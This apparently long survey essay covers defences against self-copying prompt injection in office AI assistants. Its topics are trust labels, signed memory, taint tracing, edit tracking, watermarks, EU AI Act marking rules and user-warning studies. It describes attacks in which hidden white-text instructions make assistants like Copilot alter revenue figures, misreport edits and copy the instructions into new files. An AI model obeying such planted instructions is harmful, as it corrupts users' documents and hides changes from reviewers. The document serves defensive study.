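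The weights can come from a second model that judges each source's influence, but that model has to read the hostile text, which could be written to mislead it. The alternative is to give every source in the context window a weight of 1. This marks too many entries as untrusted, but no wording in a source can lower its weight. The fixed weight seems the safer choice for stopping self-copying instructions.

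Precise labels also let a system repair tampered data. In six tests with banking tasks, Ouyang and Hou's system replaced an attacker's account number with the one on a trusted bill. It blocked all six attacks and completed five of the six tasks, while a version that only refused completed four. The researchers supplied the trusted bill data themselves, so a real system would need a reliable source for it.

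### Inside the file or on a server

A label stored inside a file stays with it when someone emails the file or copies it to a memory stick. But other programs may drop the label when they convert the file, and anyone who can edit the file may be able to change the label.

A label in the document's text is worse, because an attacker can write one too. Måløy's planted instructions were disguised as a rule about tracking sources. In Xu and colleagues' system, the software that approves actions ignores any statement of origin in the text. Writing "user-confirmed" in a memory has no effect unless the platform separately recorded the user's confirmation.

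People who edit a file can't change a label stored on the platform's server, but the server has to recognise the file when it sees it again. Zha and Wang (2026) require labels to follow a file's underlying identity and not just its path, since moving or renaming the file could otherwise clear its label (*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*). Even this fails if someone emails the file out of the company and a colleague uploads it again as a new one. The server could try to match the new upload to the original by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, but any edit changes the hash.

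Matching the text could recover many lost labels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes this for AI-written text on the web. When the text has no metadata, a tool shows other pages that contain exactly the same words. A company could index the text of files it receives from outside in the same way. When someone pasted a paragraph or uploaded an unlabelled report, the platform would look for identical passages and restore their labels. Like copy detection, this would miss paraphrases.

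It is probably best to keep the full record on the server and put a signed identifier in the file. The server would use the identifier to find the record, or match the text instead if another program had removed the identifier.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets software verify that the holder of a secret key approved an exact piece of data. In Ouyang and Hou's system, every user, agent and approved tool has a key. The writer of a memory entry signs its text, trust level and list of sources. The software discards any entry whose signature doesn't match, such as one that an attacker has changed from "untrusted" to "trusted".

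The signature does not show whether the text is safe, because an assistant that summarises a hostile document signs the summary with its own genuine key. Ouyang and Hou tested this with a scripted agent and three kinds of attack.

| Defence | Entry from an unknown writer | Hostile entry saved under the agent's name | Summary of hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
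| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Signatures and source records | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The agent followed a script, so the table shows that the rules work as designed but doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed in practice. The researchers also ran live models that summarised an outside supplier's document in one session and used the summary in another. Without protection, GPT-5.3 Codex made the unwanted tool call in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With the full system, neither model made the call, but with so few trials, the true rate for GPT-5.3 Codex could still be as high as 16%.

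Office macros have a similar weakness, since Office runs any macro validly signed with a trusted publisher's certificate. If Copilot signed every report it wrote, reports carrying injected instructions would have valid signatures too. The signature would help trace the spread only if it also covered the list of files Copilot had read.

### When the label is missing

A signature prevents an attacker from forging a trusted label, but it can't prevent someone from deleting an untrusted one. The effect of deleting a label depends on how the system treats unlabeled files. Mark of the Web places fewer restrictions on files without a mark, so every program that drops the mark makes the file appear safer.

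Zha and Wang use the opposite default. Only files from a signed, trusted starting set begin as clean, and anything a user provides, downloads or syncs from elsewhere begins as untrusted. Xu and colleagues do not let memories of unknown origin justify any action, and rank them below even memories from web pages. Under either rule, losing a label can only lower a file's trust level.

This default would be hard to introduce in an existing company, where every file starts without a label. If the assistant treated them all as untrusted, it would refuse much ordinary work. Under a less strict rule, the assistant could use unlabelled files as material for a draft, but not as grounds for sending email, overwriting other files or saving memories. The platform could add labels as people changed the files. Files last edited before the company had an assistant are somewhat safer, because its assistant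 cannot have copied instructions into them, though an outsider may have planted instructions there.

A platform also has to switch its labels on. Måløy found earlier in 2026 that outside emails could make Copilot in Outlook misreport meeting times or insert internal material into replies. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Microsoft's fix works only for companies that have enabled the external sender flag, a label of origin, in their email service.

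### Controlling files that agents reload

Some agents keep notes, settings and task lists in files, which a timer or a new session reloads into the context window without anyone asking. Zha and Wang used this behaviour to spread injected instructions on three open-source agent frameworks, which they do not name. They found 31 places where a carrier of these instructions could persist. Starting from a single message, their attacks reached three agents in a chain with no further human action.

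On one framework, ordinary permissions stopped the attack completely only when the researchers turned off both messaging and file-writing, which also prevented the agent from doing its work. With only messaging off, the instructions stayed in the agent's files but could not spread. Turning off only file-writing kept them from persisting, but they could still spread.

In May 2026 Zha and Wang proposed a temporal re-entry defence, which looks for a sequence of events: an agent writes untrusted content to a file, the content returns to a model's context window, and the model then takes a high-risk action. The main rule is

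untrusted file + loading its text into the model + high-risk permissions → refuse.

A program that only checks a file and returns a fixed result, such as "valid" or "invalid", can still read it. The defence treats four kinds of material differently:

- Files that define the agent's identity and policies are sealed. The agent can't change them, and only a signed update from an administrator can.
- The agent may write ordinary files after reading outside content, but they get an untrusted label. It can load them later only after giving up its high-risk permissions.
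- New memories go into a holding area that does not load automatically. Software moves an entry to trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format and meets limits on its source, scope, authority and lifetime. A free-form instruction about future behaviour doesn't fit the format.
- After reading an outside email or web page, the agent can still summarise and analyse but cannot message other agents or change its memory without approval. It regains these permissions after a context reset or a check by software outside the model.

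Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of the three frameworks. It blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated, and they say that ordinary work continued. But they published no task completion rates, delays or numbers of runs, so it is unclear how much the defence disrupts or slows that work. The two models in their comparison of attack success, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also old.

They prove that an attacker's content cannot complete the sequence, however many agents are involved, as long as the software controls every relevant read and action, labels persist between sessions, files start with correct labels and the model cannot clear its own labels. The proof follows fairly directly from these conditions, but they are hard to meet in an office, especially where files pass through programs that the platform doesn't control.

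In the Word case, the colleague's assistant could open the affected report only with reduced permissions, so the instructions could not make the assistant send files out or save a memory. But, as with FIDES and CaMeL, the instructions could still copy themselves into a new report, because the defence allows ordinary output files. A person might then email the new report, which the agent's software does not control. The defence would limit the damage while the label lasted but would not reliably stop the copying. It would also restrict the assistant whenever a user reopened a draft based on an outside source.

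### What labels cost in memory

Motwani (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of keeping labels in an assistant's memory in *Ask, Forget, Repair*. Six models each worked through simulated runs of 60 sessions, paying invoices and sending reports for 20 invented companies. Outside documents contained 150 planted items per model, such as false account numbers. A request that depended on the same topic as a planted item came 1 to 40 sessions later.

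Motwani compared memory without labels, memory with labels that the model could see, and memory with labels that software also enforced. The software asked the user before it acted on an untrusted value. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns come from runs with no planted items.

| Model | Attacks: no labels | Attacks: shown | Attacks: enforced | Done without asking: no labels | Done without asking: shown | Done without asking: enforced |
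|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Visible labels were almost enough for four models. When a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available and a model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When only untrusted entries were available, Llama used them for 347 of 349 actions, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did. Enforcement stopped every attack except 5% of those on Llama, which succeeded because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten.

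With enforcement, every model completed 86% of requests without involving the user. Each run had 105 requests and 15 legitimate facts from outside documents. Each fact required one exchange with the user, which accounts for the other 14% of requests. After that, the system remembered the fact as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the assistant relies on, not on how often it uses them.

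Careful models did worse with visible labels alone because of how the memory system merged entries. Every five sessions, it combined entries on the same topic. If it combined a user's statement with an untrusted note, the merged entry was marked untrusted and later expired, so the model asked the user for the same information again. Of Sonnet's 130 exchanges with the user, 55 were about something the user had already supplied. Enforcement avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted entries. An office suite should do the same when it combines notes or search results.

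The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence. The simulated user always knew the right answer to the model's questions. A real user might copy the account number from the same hostile email, which would give the false number a trusted label.

### Finding every descendant of a bad file

The records that carry labels can also help an administrator clean up after an attack. If every file and memory entry lists its sources, they can do this in five steps.

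1. Follow the sources backwards from the first suspicious report to the file that introduced the instructions.
2. List everything that used this file, then everything that used those items, and so on.
3. Stop people from sharing the listed files and stop assistants from loading the listed files and memories.
4. Inspect each file, and either remove the injected text and correct the figures or restore an earlier version.
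5. Delete the affected memory entries before the assistants resume work.

The list of descendants can grow quickly. If each file is used to make three later ones, one bad file has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 descendants after three generations. Many may be harmless, because an assistant can read a bad file without copying anything from it. Checks for hidden text and copied passages can help decide which files to inspect first. Finding wrong figures requires a separate comparison with the accounts.

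To trace text between sessions, the platform must save the labels with the text. In Cai and Wen's example, an agent stores a financial forecast and uses it in an operations report three days later. Their system, NeuroTaint, saves its tracking data at the end of the first session and reloads it in the second, so an investigator can connect the report to the original document.

Motwani tested memory clean-up by withdrawing every document that had contained a planted item. With labels, this removed all the planted items that the models had saved, but without them 67–93% remained because the notes did not name their sources. Motwani did not count how many legitimate memories were lost. The labels covered whole sessions, so the clean-up would also delete a correct fact that the assistant had noted in the same session as a hostile document.

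Searching by writer is less precise than searching by source. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that records which agent wrote each entry, through which channel, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. An administrator can isolate everything from one agent, but in the Word case that would put all of an employee's legitimate work under suspicion because of one bad source. The trust score also reacts slowly. In a test where an agent behaved well and then began to write contradictory entries, its score fell by 72%, but the first bad entries would have been stored with a good score.

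The history needs protection because an attacker who could delete entries could hide the route an injected instruction took. Ouyang and Hou keep a log that the system can only add to. Deleting a memory adds a signed record of the deletion and its reason, and the log keeps proof that the memory existed. An administrator can use these records to confirm that the clean-up reached every item on the list.

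Removing injected instructions requires cleaning both the assistant's memory and the files. If only the memory is reset, the assistant can pick up the instructions again from old files still in circulation. Even at the lowest rates measured in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a clean assistant has about a 12% chance of being affected again each time it reads a file, or 73% over ten reads if the reads are independent. If only the files are cleaned, an assistant with an affected memory can write the instructions into the next file.

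### Privacy and files from other companies

A complete record of sources also shows what employees have been reading. If a budget report lists a confidential redundancy plan among its sources, anyone who can see the record learns that the plan exists. Ouyang and Hou store hashes of the source data, which hides the name, but a person who has a copy of the plan can compute its hash and confirm that someone used it. Random identifiers would avoid this if the table matching them to sources were kept on the server and only investigators could open it.

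Another difficulty is that Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for their personal data to be erased in certain cases. *SuperLocalMemory* keeps all its data on the user's machine and stores learned patterns in a separate database to make erasure easier. A company-wide record can't stay on one employee's machine, because tracing has to connect different employees' files. The platform could erase a document's text and its author's name but keep an identifier and the links between files, though it would need legal advice on whether those links still count as personal data.

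Text matching also raises a privacy problem. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that AI companies could let search engines index records from their free models. A business would not want its drafts in such an index, so it would have to build a private one, which could not match text that had only appeared elsewhere.

Labels are hardest to maintain between companies. A supplier's signature can prove that a file came from the supplier, but the supplier's assistant may have read a carrier. The receiving company should therefore treat the file as outside material even if it arrives with a trusted label. It can safely accept a label that lowers the file's trust level and ignore one that raises it.

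Tracing also stops at the company's boundary unless the platforms on both sides cooperate. If a supplier finds a carrier, it could send its customers the identifiers of the affected files, and their platforms could look up and quarantine every descendant without seeing the supplier's internal records. The platforms would need a common format for the identifiers and would have to preserve them when people renamed, converted or edited the files.

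## Showing users what the assistant changed

Source records help an administrator trace a wrong figure once someone notices it, and the user who requested the edit usually has the first chance to notice. If the assistant halves a revenue figure, checks for hidden and copied text miss the change, because the new figure is visible and need not match anything in a source. The user can still catch it if the application shows the old figure next to the new one.

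### How the application finds the changes

The application doesn't have to ask the model what it changed, because it can compare the document before and after the edit.

1. Before the assistant edits anything, the application saves a copy of the document, including headers, footnotes, comments, hidden text and formatting.
2. The assistant edits through the writing tool, and the application logs each edit.
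3. The application compares the saved copy with the result and lists every insertion, deletion and formatting change.
4. It records each change under the assistant's name, with the time, the user's request and the files that were in the context window.
5. It shows the changes in the document, and the user accepts or rejects them.
6. It keeps the record on the server after the user has decided.

The log separates the assistant's edits from anything the user typed in the meantime. The comparison catches changes that the log missed.

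To compare two texts, software commonly looks for the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, as ROUGE-L does for a draft and its source. It marks every other word as deleted or inserted. If the old text has m words, the new one has n and the shared series has c, the number of marked words is

D = (m − c) + (n − c) = m + n − 2c.

As with copy detection, injected instructions can't alter the result of the comparison. But the comparison covers only the parts of the file that the developer included. If it leaves out the data behind a chart, an assistant could change the chart and the edit would not be marked.

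Linking a change to its source is harder than showing the change, because software can't determine which file influenced which word. The application can list all the files the model had read, search them for the inserted passage or number, and link to any exact match. A citation from the model is weaker evidence, because an injection that changed the text can also influence the citation.

### Summaries written by the model

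An assistant can also describe its own edits. Microsoft (2025) lists a summary of changes as a feature of Agent Mode, the earlier name for Edit with Copilot. A summary is quicker to read than a page of marked text, but if the model writes it, injected instructions in the context window can affect the summary as well as the edits. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot changed the figures and copied the instructions without telling the user. An assistant can also leave out a change when there is no attack, because a model that miscopies a number has no separate record of the mistake.

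In the Microsoft announcement *Copilot in Word*, Hendrich (2026) suggests a prompt that has Copilot summarize all unresolved tracked changes and comments in a "Review Summary" at the top of the document. This is safer than a summary alone, because the tracked changes stay in the file for the user to check. But Copilot has to read any injected paragraph among those changes, and its summary becomes part of the document that the next assistant reads.

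A platform could make the model's summaries of its edits more reliable by numbering the computed changes and requiring the model to cite the numbers. Software would then list every change the summary left out. The model could still describe a halved figure as a correction, so the application should print the old and new text beside each description.

### A request to improve the wording

Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve the wording of a quarterly report. The assistant finds a market analysis that contains injected instructions, and it changes one sentence as follows:

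- Before: "Revenue for the third quarter came in at $48.2 million, which was an increase of 6% on the quarter before."
- After: "Third-quarter revenue was $24.1 million, up 6% on the previous quarter."

It also adds a 60-word paragraph of copied instructions in white type underneath.

The old sentence has 20 words and the new one has 11. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, they share six words in the same order: revenue, million, 6%, on, the, quarter. The comparison marks the other 19 words, 14 as deleted and 5 as added. Seventeen of these are part of the improvement the user wanted, and the other two are the old and new revenue figures.

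| What changed | Tracked changes | Plain-text comparison | Rendered page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Old and new words | Old and new words | New sentence only |
| Revenue figure | $48.2 struck out, $24.1 inserted | $48.2 removed, $24.1 added | $24.1, which looks normal |
| White paragraph | An insertion, readable in some views | All 60 words, in ordinary type | Blank space |

The user can read the white paragraph in some views of tracked changes but not others. Word's All Markup view normally shows inserted text in a colour assigned to the reviewer, which makes white type readable. Simple Markup shows the page as it will look once the changes are accepted, with only a line in the margin beside each change, so the user would see a line next to an empty space. If the paragraph had the Hidden attribute, it could stay out of sight in both views.

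A plain-text comparison doesn't have this problem, because it discards colour. Smith recommends exporting a document to plain text for this reason, and notes that Word's built-in tool for finding hidden data, Document Inspector, does not detect white text on a white background. However, the comparison doesn't show that the paragraph was invisible, so a user might take it for an odd but harmless note.

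The rendered page alone is the least informative of the three. But if the application checked the new words against the page, as PhantomLint does with incoming files, it could warn the user that the assistant had added 60 words that readers cannot see.

Software can also separate the changed figure from the changes in wording. It can list the numbers in each version and find that $48.2 million has disappeared and $24.1 million is new, without checking which is correct. Since the user asked only for better wording, the application could show this change first and exclude it from any "accept all" button. Smith advises comparing names, dates, totals, conclusions and links with the source, and software could list most of these in the same way.

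A list of numbers can miss a changed conclusion, because it would be identical if the assistant had changed "up 6%" to "down 6%". It would also miss two figures that had swapped places, and it would raise false alarms when the assistant rounded a number or changed its units. The full comparison therefore has to stay available beneath the list. How many users would look at it depends on how people respond to warnings and marked text.

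### How Copilot, Gemini and Claude mark their edits

The three main assistants for office documents differ in what they do by default.

| Assistant | Marks edits by default | Asks before changing the text |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Word | No, only when Track Changes is on | In shared documents |
| Gemini in Google Docs | Yes, as suggestions | Yes |
| Claude for Word | No, the user has to enter a tracked changes mode | Before operations that Anthropic considers risky |

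According to Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word*, Copilot opens in Edit mode, where it changes the document directly, and users who only want answers have to select "Chat only". In February Microsoft (2026) described all such changes as reviewable and reversible. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* explains that users can undo them or return to an earlier version, but Word tracks them only if Track Changes is already on. The page also warns that Copilot may delete a comment when it edits the paragraph the comment is attached to, so an edit could remove both a revenue figure and a colleague's note questioning it.

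Microsoft's documents conflict on whether Copilot can turn on tracking. The help page lists this as something Copilot cannot do, but in a message to administrators on 8 June, Microsoft (2026) announced that users could turn on Track Changes from Copilot and gave an example prompt. The help page still describes the editing feature as rolling out, so it is probably out of date on this point. Either way, the user has to think of turning tracking on. Hendrich presents tracking as an option for work that needs an audit trail, and someone who asks for a routine quarterly report may not expect to need one.

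For shared documents, Copilot shows a preview in the chat pane and waits for approval, although one of the two help pages mentions this only for edits that use Work IQ. Neither page specifies whether the application computes the preview or the model writes it, which matters if injected instructions have affected the model. Copilot shows no such preview for a report drafted in a private file, even though its author may share it later.

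Google's default is better suited to catching an altered figure. Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs* describes edits that appear as suggestions in the document, which the user accepts one by one or all together. The feature works on desktop computers and in English. 9to5Google (2026) reports that these edits stay private until the user approves them. If so, a colleague's assistant should not encounter an injected paragraph while it is still a suggestion.

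Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* describes a mode in which the company's Word add-in makes every edit a tracked revision, with the old text shown as a deletion and the new text as an insertion. It also warns that testing found ways to manipulate the add-in into changing contract terms or financial figures, and tells users to review tracked changes before accepting them. Because Anthropic has confirmed this risk, tracking would be a sensible default.

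The add-in leaves investigators few records beyond the document itself. Its activity does not appear in Anthropic's audit logs for business customers, and the chat history stays in the user's browser, where the user can clear it. An administrator who finds a tracked change in the file might have no way to learn which request produced it.

None of these companies' help articles specifies whose name appears on the tracked edits. Word normally uses the name in the user's account or settings, so an assistant's edits may look like the employee's own unless the developer arranges otherwise. An employer can check this in a minute by asking the assistant for a small change and looking at the name on it.

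Programmers have a more durable system. Git, the version-control program most of them use, saves a snapshot of a project each time a programmer records a set of changes, called a commit. It can compare any two snapshots line by line and list which commit last changed each line. Some coding assistants add their names to this history. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude Code by default added a line to its commit messages naming Claude as a co-author. But that line covers the whole commit, including anything the programmer typed, and the programmer can remove it.

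### After acceptance, export and copying

Accepting a tracked change in Word removes the mark, the reviewer's name and the date from the document. Comparing the document with an earlier version in the file's history may still reveal that a figure was changed, but not who changed it if both the user and the assistant have edited the file since that version.

A PDF contains the change marks only if the user exports them, and a plain-text file contains none. Text pasted into another document often loses them too. The change record, like a trust label, therefore needs to be stored on the server.

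Keeping old text can also spread injected instructions. Text deleted with Track Changes on stays in the file until someone accepts the deletion. Claude for Word reads tracked changes, and Anthropic lists them among the places where attackers hide instructions. A user could delete an injected paragraph and send the file to a colleague, whose assistant could still read the instructions. The application's own change record carries the same risk if an assistant can open it. Assistants should receive deleted text only when the user asks them to review the changes, and the platform should treat that text as untrusted.

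### New drafts and heavy rewriting

The share of words that a comparison marks, counting both versions, is

D / (m + n) = 1 − 2c / (m + n).

In the revenue sentence, this share is 19 out of 31, or 61%. A thorough rewrite leaves few words in the same order, so the share approaches 100%. A new draft has no earlier version, so m and c are both 0 and the share is exactly 100%. When every word is marked, the marks don't show the user where to look. In Måløy's demonstration, the user asked for a new report, so every word would be marked.

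The application can instead compare a new draft with its sources. It searches the files the assistant read for each number, name, date and quotation in the draft, and shows the user any match. In the example, the company's accounts contain $48.2 million, and no file contains $24.1 million unless the attacker put it there. If the attacker did, the application would show that the figure for the company's revenue matched only an outside market analysis. A user should find that suspicious, and the platform could use the trust labels on the two files to flag it automatically.

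A match on a figure such as 6% is weak because that figure will turn up by chance in many files, whereas $48.2 million probably won't. Totals and growth rates that the assistant has calculated may match nothing, even when they are correct. The assistant could enter these as formulas, so that ordinary software does the arithmetic and displays the figures it used.

Heavy rewriting needs a different display. The application can pair each new paragraph with the most similar old one, list the facts that differ, and hide the wording changes until the user asks to see them. Pairing also helps when a paragraph has moved. A simple comparison shows the moved paragraph as one long deletion and one long insertion, so a changed figure within it is easy to miss. If the application first matches the paragraph with its old version, it can show the figure as the only difference.

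If an assistant makes ten rounds of edits and the application compares only the last two versions, a figure altered in the second round no longer shows as a change. The application should instead compare the current document with the last version a person reviewed.

None of this catches a false claim that contains no checkable detail, such as when a new draft says demand will fall but the sources predict a rise. A second model could compare the draft's meaning with that of its sources, but it would have to read the injected instructions to do so.

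### Watermarks and signed metadata

AI companies have recently begun to mark text for another purpose as well, to disclose that AI produced it. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A model often has several plausible options for the next token, and the watermarking system influences which one it picks (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*, 2026).

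In a simplified version of a text watermark, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two equal groups at each step, and the system slightly favours one group. In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 would come from the favoured groups, give or take 7, so a count of 120 would be unlikely to occur by chance. In a 20-token sentence, the same bias would produce about 12 favoured tokens where chance would produce 10, give or take 2, and that difference is too small to be evidence of a watermark. Detecting a watermark therefore requires a fairly long passage, and no watermark could single out a changed revenue figure.

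Editing quickly weakens a text watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, cites OpenAI's figures showing that its detector catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. Detection falls to 17% when a quarter of the words change, and an employee revising an assistant's draft could easily change that many. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations, and says it is giving researchers access to detection first.

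Anthropic's watermark adds no hidden characters, so a scanner for invisible text won't flag it as an attack. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), it indicates only the likelihood that Claude was involved in the writing, and nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat. CyberInsider reports that the watermark remains detectable after someone copies the text elsewhere, which is an advantage over tracked changes.

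That advantage may not extend to copied instructions. A model copying a paragraph word for word has almost no choice of tokens, so the watermark has little to influence. In the quarterly report, the assistant's legitimate rewriting could carry a detectable watermark while the injected paragraph carried none.

Under C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the program that creates or edits a file attaches a signed record of what it did, and later software can check that nobody has altered the record. Anthropic uses C2PA for generated files in formats such as .svg, .png and .jpg, according to the United Nations University. Microsoft adds metadata to images, video and audio made in Microsoft 365 to disclose the use of AI, and the system it described at the end of November extends marking to text. A signed record could in principle list every change, but one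 that only discloses AI editing would not show users whether the assistant had corrected a comma or halved a revenue figure.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has done much to spread these marks. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that period has now ended. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

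The Act does not prescribe a technique, but a voluntary code of practice is more specific. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* presents the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, the code calls for both signed metadata and a watermark in Word files and PDFs, which can carry metadata, but only a watermark for text in a chat window. Text under 200 tokens needs no mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* confirms that the company has signed the code and that Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August support marking from the start.

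The Act exempts assistive functions for standard editing and systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission published guidance on these terms on 20 July in *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). According to Orrick, the guidelines exempt grammar correction, formatting and minor polishing, but not rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. A request to improve the wording of a report could fall on either side. Halving the revenue figure clearly changes the meaning, but the resulting mark would show only that AI had worked on the document.

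Article 50(4) separately covers text that organisations publish to inform people about matters of public interest. If AI wrote or altered such a text, the organisation has to tell its readers. The guidelines do not count a company's internal documents as published, so this duty would not cover a carrier that circulates among colleagues, but it can cover a report to investors. The December extension applied only to providers' duties under Article 50(2), although the Commission's page on the code describes it more loosely.

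An organisation can leave out this disclosure if a competent person has reviewed the substance of the text, including its facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Checking only the spelling is not enough. The organisation can also lose the exception if AI makes a substantive change after the review. A computed change record could show whether this happened, because it would list every edit the assistant made after the reviewer approved the text. A watermark can't show this because it doesn't record when the AI was involved.

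## Whether people notice warnings and marked changes

An alert about hidden text or a mark on a changed revenue figure helps only if someone notices it and acts. No one seems to have published a test of whether office workers catch injected changes in a document that marks its edits. But researchers have studied how people respond to security warnings, permission requests from AI agents, AI edits and long lists of changes, and these tasks have a lot in common with reviewing a draft from Copilot.

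### Getting used to warnings

People quickly stop paying attention to a repeated warning. Psychologists call this habituation, and it happens without any decision to ignore it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues recorded brain activity while people viewed security warnings. Activity in the visual areas fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

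Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, tested whether habituation changes what people do. For three weeks, 102 students chose and rated phone apps from an online store. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app with one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. The students saw about five of these warnings a day.

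*Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that students whose warnings always looked the same obeyed them much less by the end of the study, while obedience fell far more slowly among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance. It puts the benefit of the changing design at 20 percent.

The students' task was easier than an office worker's would be, because they knew which permissions to refuse. An office worker who learns that a supplier's file contains hidden text has to work out whether it matters. Most hidden-text alerts may also be false alarms, so users would learn that dismissing them is safe.

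People obey some warnings but often click past others. In May 2013, Firefox users clicked past 7% of the browser's malware warnings, while Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate.

### Noticing that an assistant is compromised

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the Word attack. In it, 303 people worked with AI assistants on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers had compromised every assistant, in one case through a hidden note in a résumé, and afterwards asked the participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

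Among people who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something, including those who answered "unsure". This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Fewer people could say what the attack was (2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert). The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact differences are uncertain, but about three-quarters of the people who saw the alert noticed nothing.

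The alert helped most when checking was easy. It raised detection from 6% to 40% for a cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from 8% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9% to 15% for email. A changed revenue figure would be easy to check if the application showed the old figure beside it, but much harder if the user had to look it up in the accounts.

Warnings can also backfire, because people who missed the attack often trusted the assistant more after seeing reminders or alerts, which they took as a sign of a careful system. People also don't judge their own vigilance very well. Three-quarters of participants had felt confident they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than the rest.

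If everyone who noticed something stopped the injected text from spreading, the interrupting alert would lower a reproduction number of 2.1 to about 1.6, and the opening notice would lower it to 1.9. Both numbers are above 1, so the injection would keep spreading.

### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents have traditionally asked for permission before running commands, so there is good data on how people respond. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. They may read plans more closely,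 or just have stronger opinions about how to do the work.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

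The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier let through (6 of 116), which is below their overall rate. A platform should therefore not assume that users will catch what its software misses.

Anthropic used this study to justify a change to its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had little effect on them. People may be more careful with their own company's accounts. However, the decline over a session matches the earlier findings on habituation.

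Many users avoid approval requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some had both problems.

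A platform shouldn't treat frequent approval as permission to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. It also describes a participant who refused several requests, after which the agent carried on with a different approach. In Word, an assistant that is still following injected instructions could put a rejected paragraph back into the next draft, so the application should also withhold the paragraph's source from the assistant.

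### Accepting an AI's edits

*Beyond the Chat* (2023) comes closest to testing marked AI edits. It describes InkSync, an experimental editor in which GPT-4 suggested changes to a travel agency's emails. The researchers had the model add subtle factual errors to about half of its suggestions. The 35 participants kept out 23.4% of the wrong edits on their own, and 43.5% when the editor warned them about new information and offered web searches to check it. Each check took 44 seconds on average.

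Participants also audited finished emails in which the AI's text was highlighted. When an email had both the warnings and an audit, people stopped or found 73% of the wrong edits, three times the unaided rate. The other 27% still got through, even though the emails were no more than 400 words, much shorter than a quarterly report.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, and 31% of these students accepted all eight. In another group, which could accept all the suggestions with a single choice, 32% did so. Deciding on each suggestion separately therefore did not make students noticeably less likely to accept everything.

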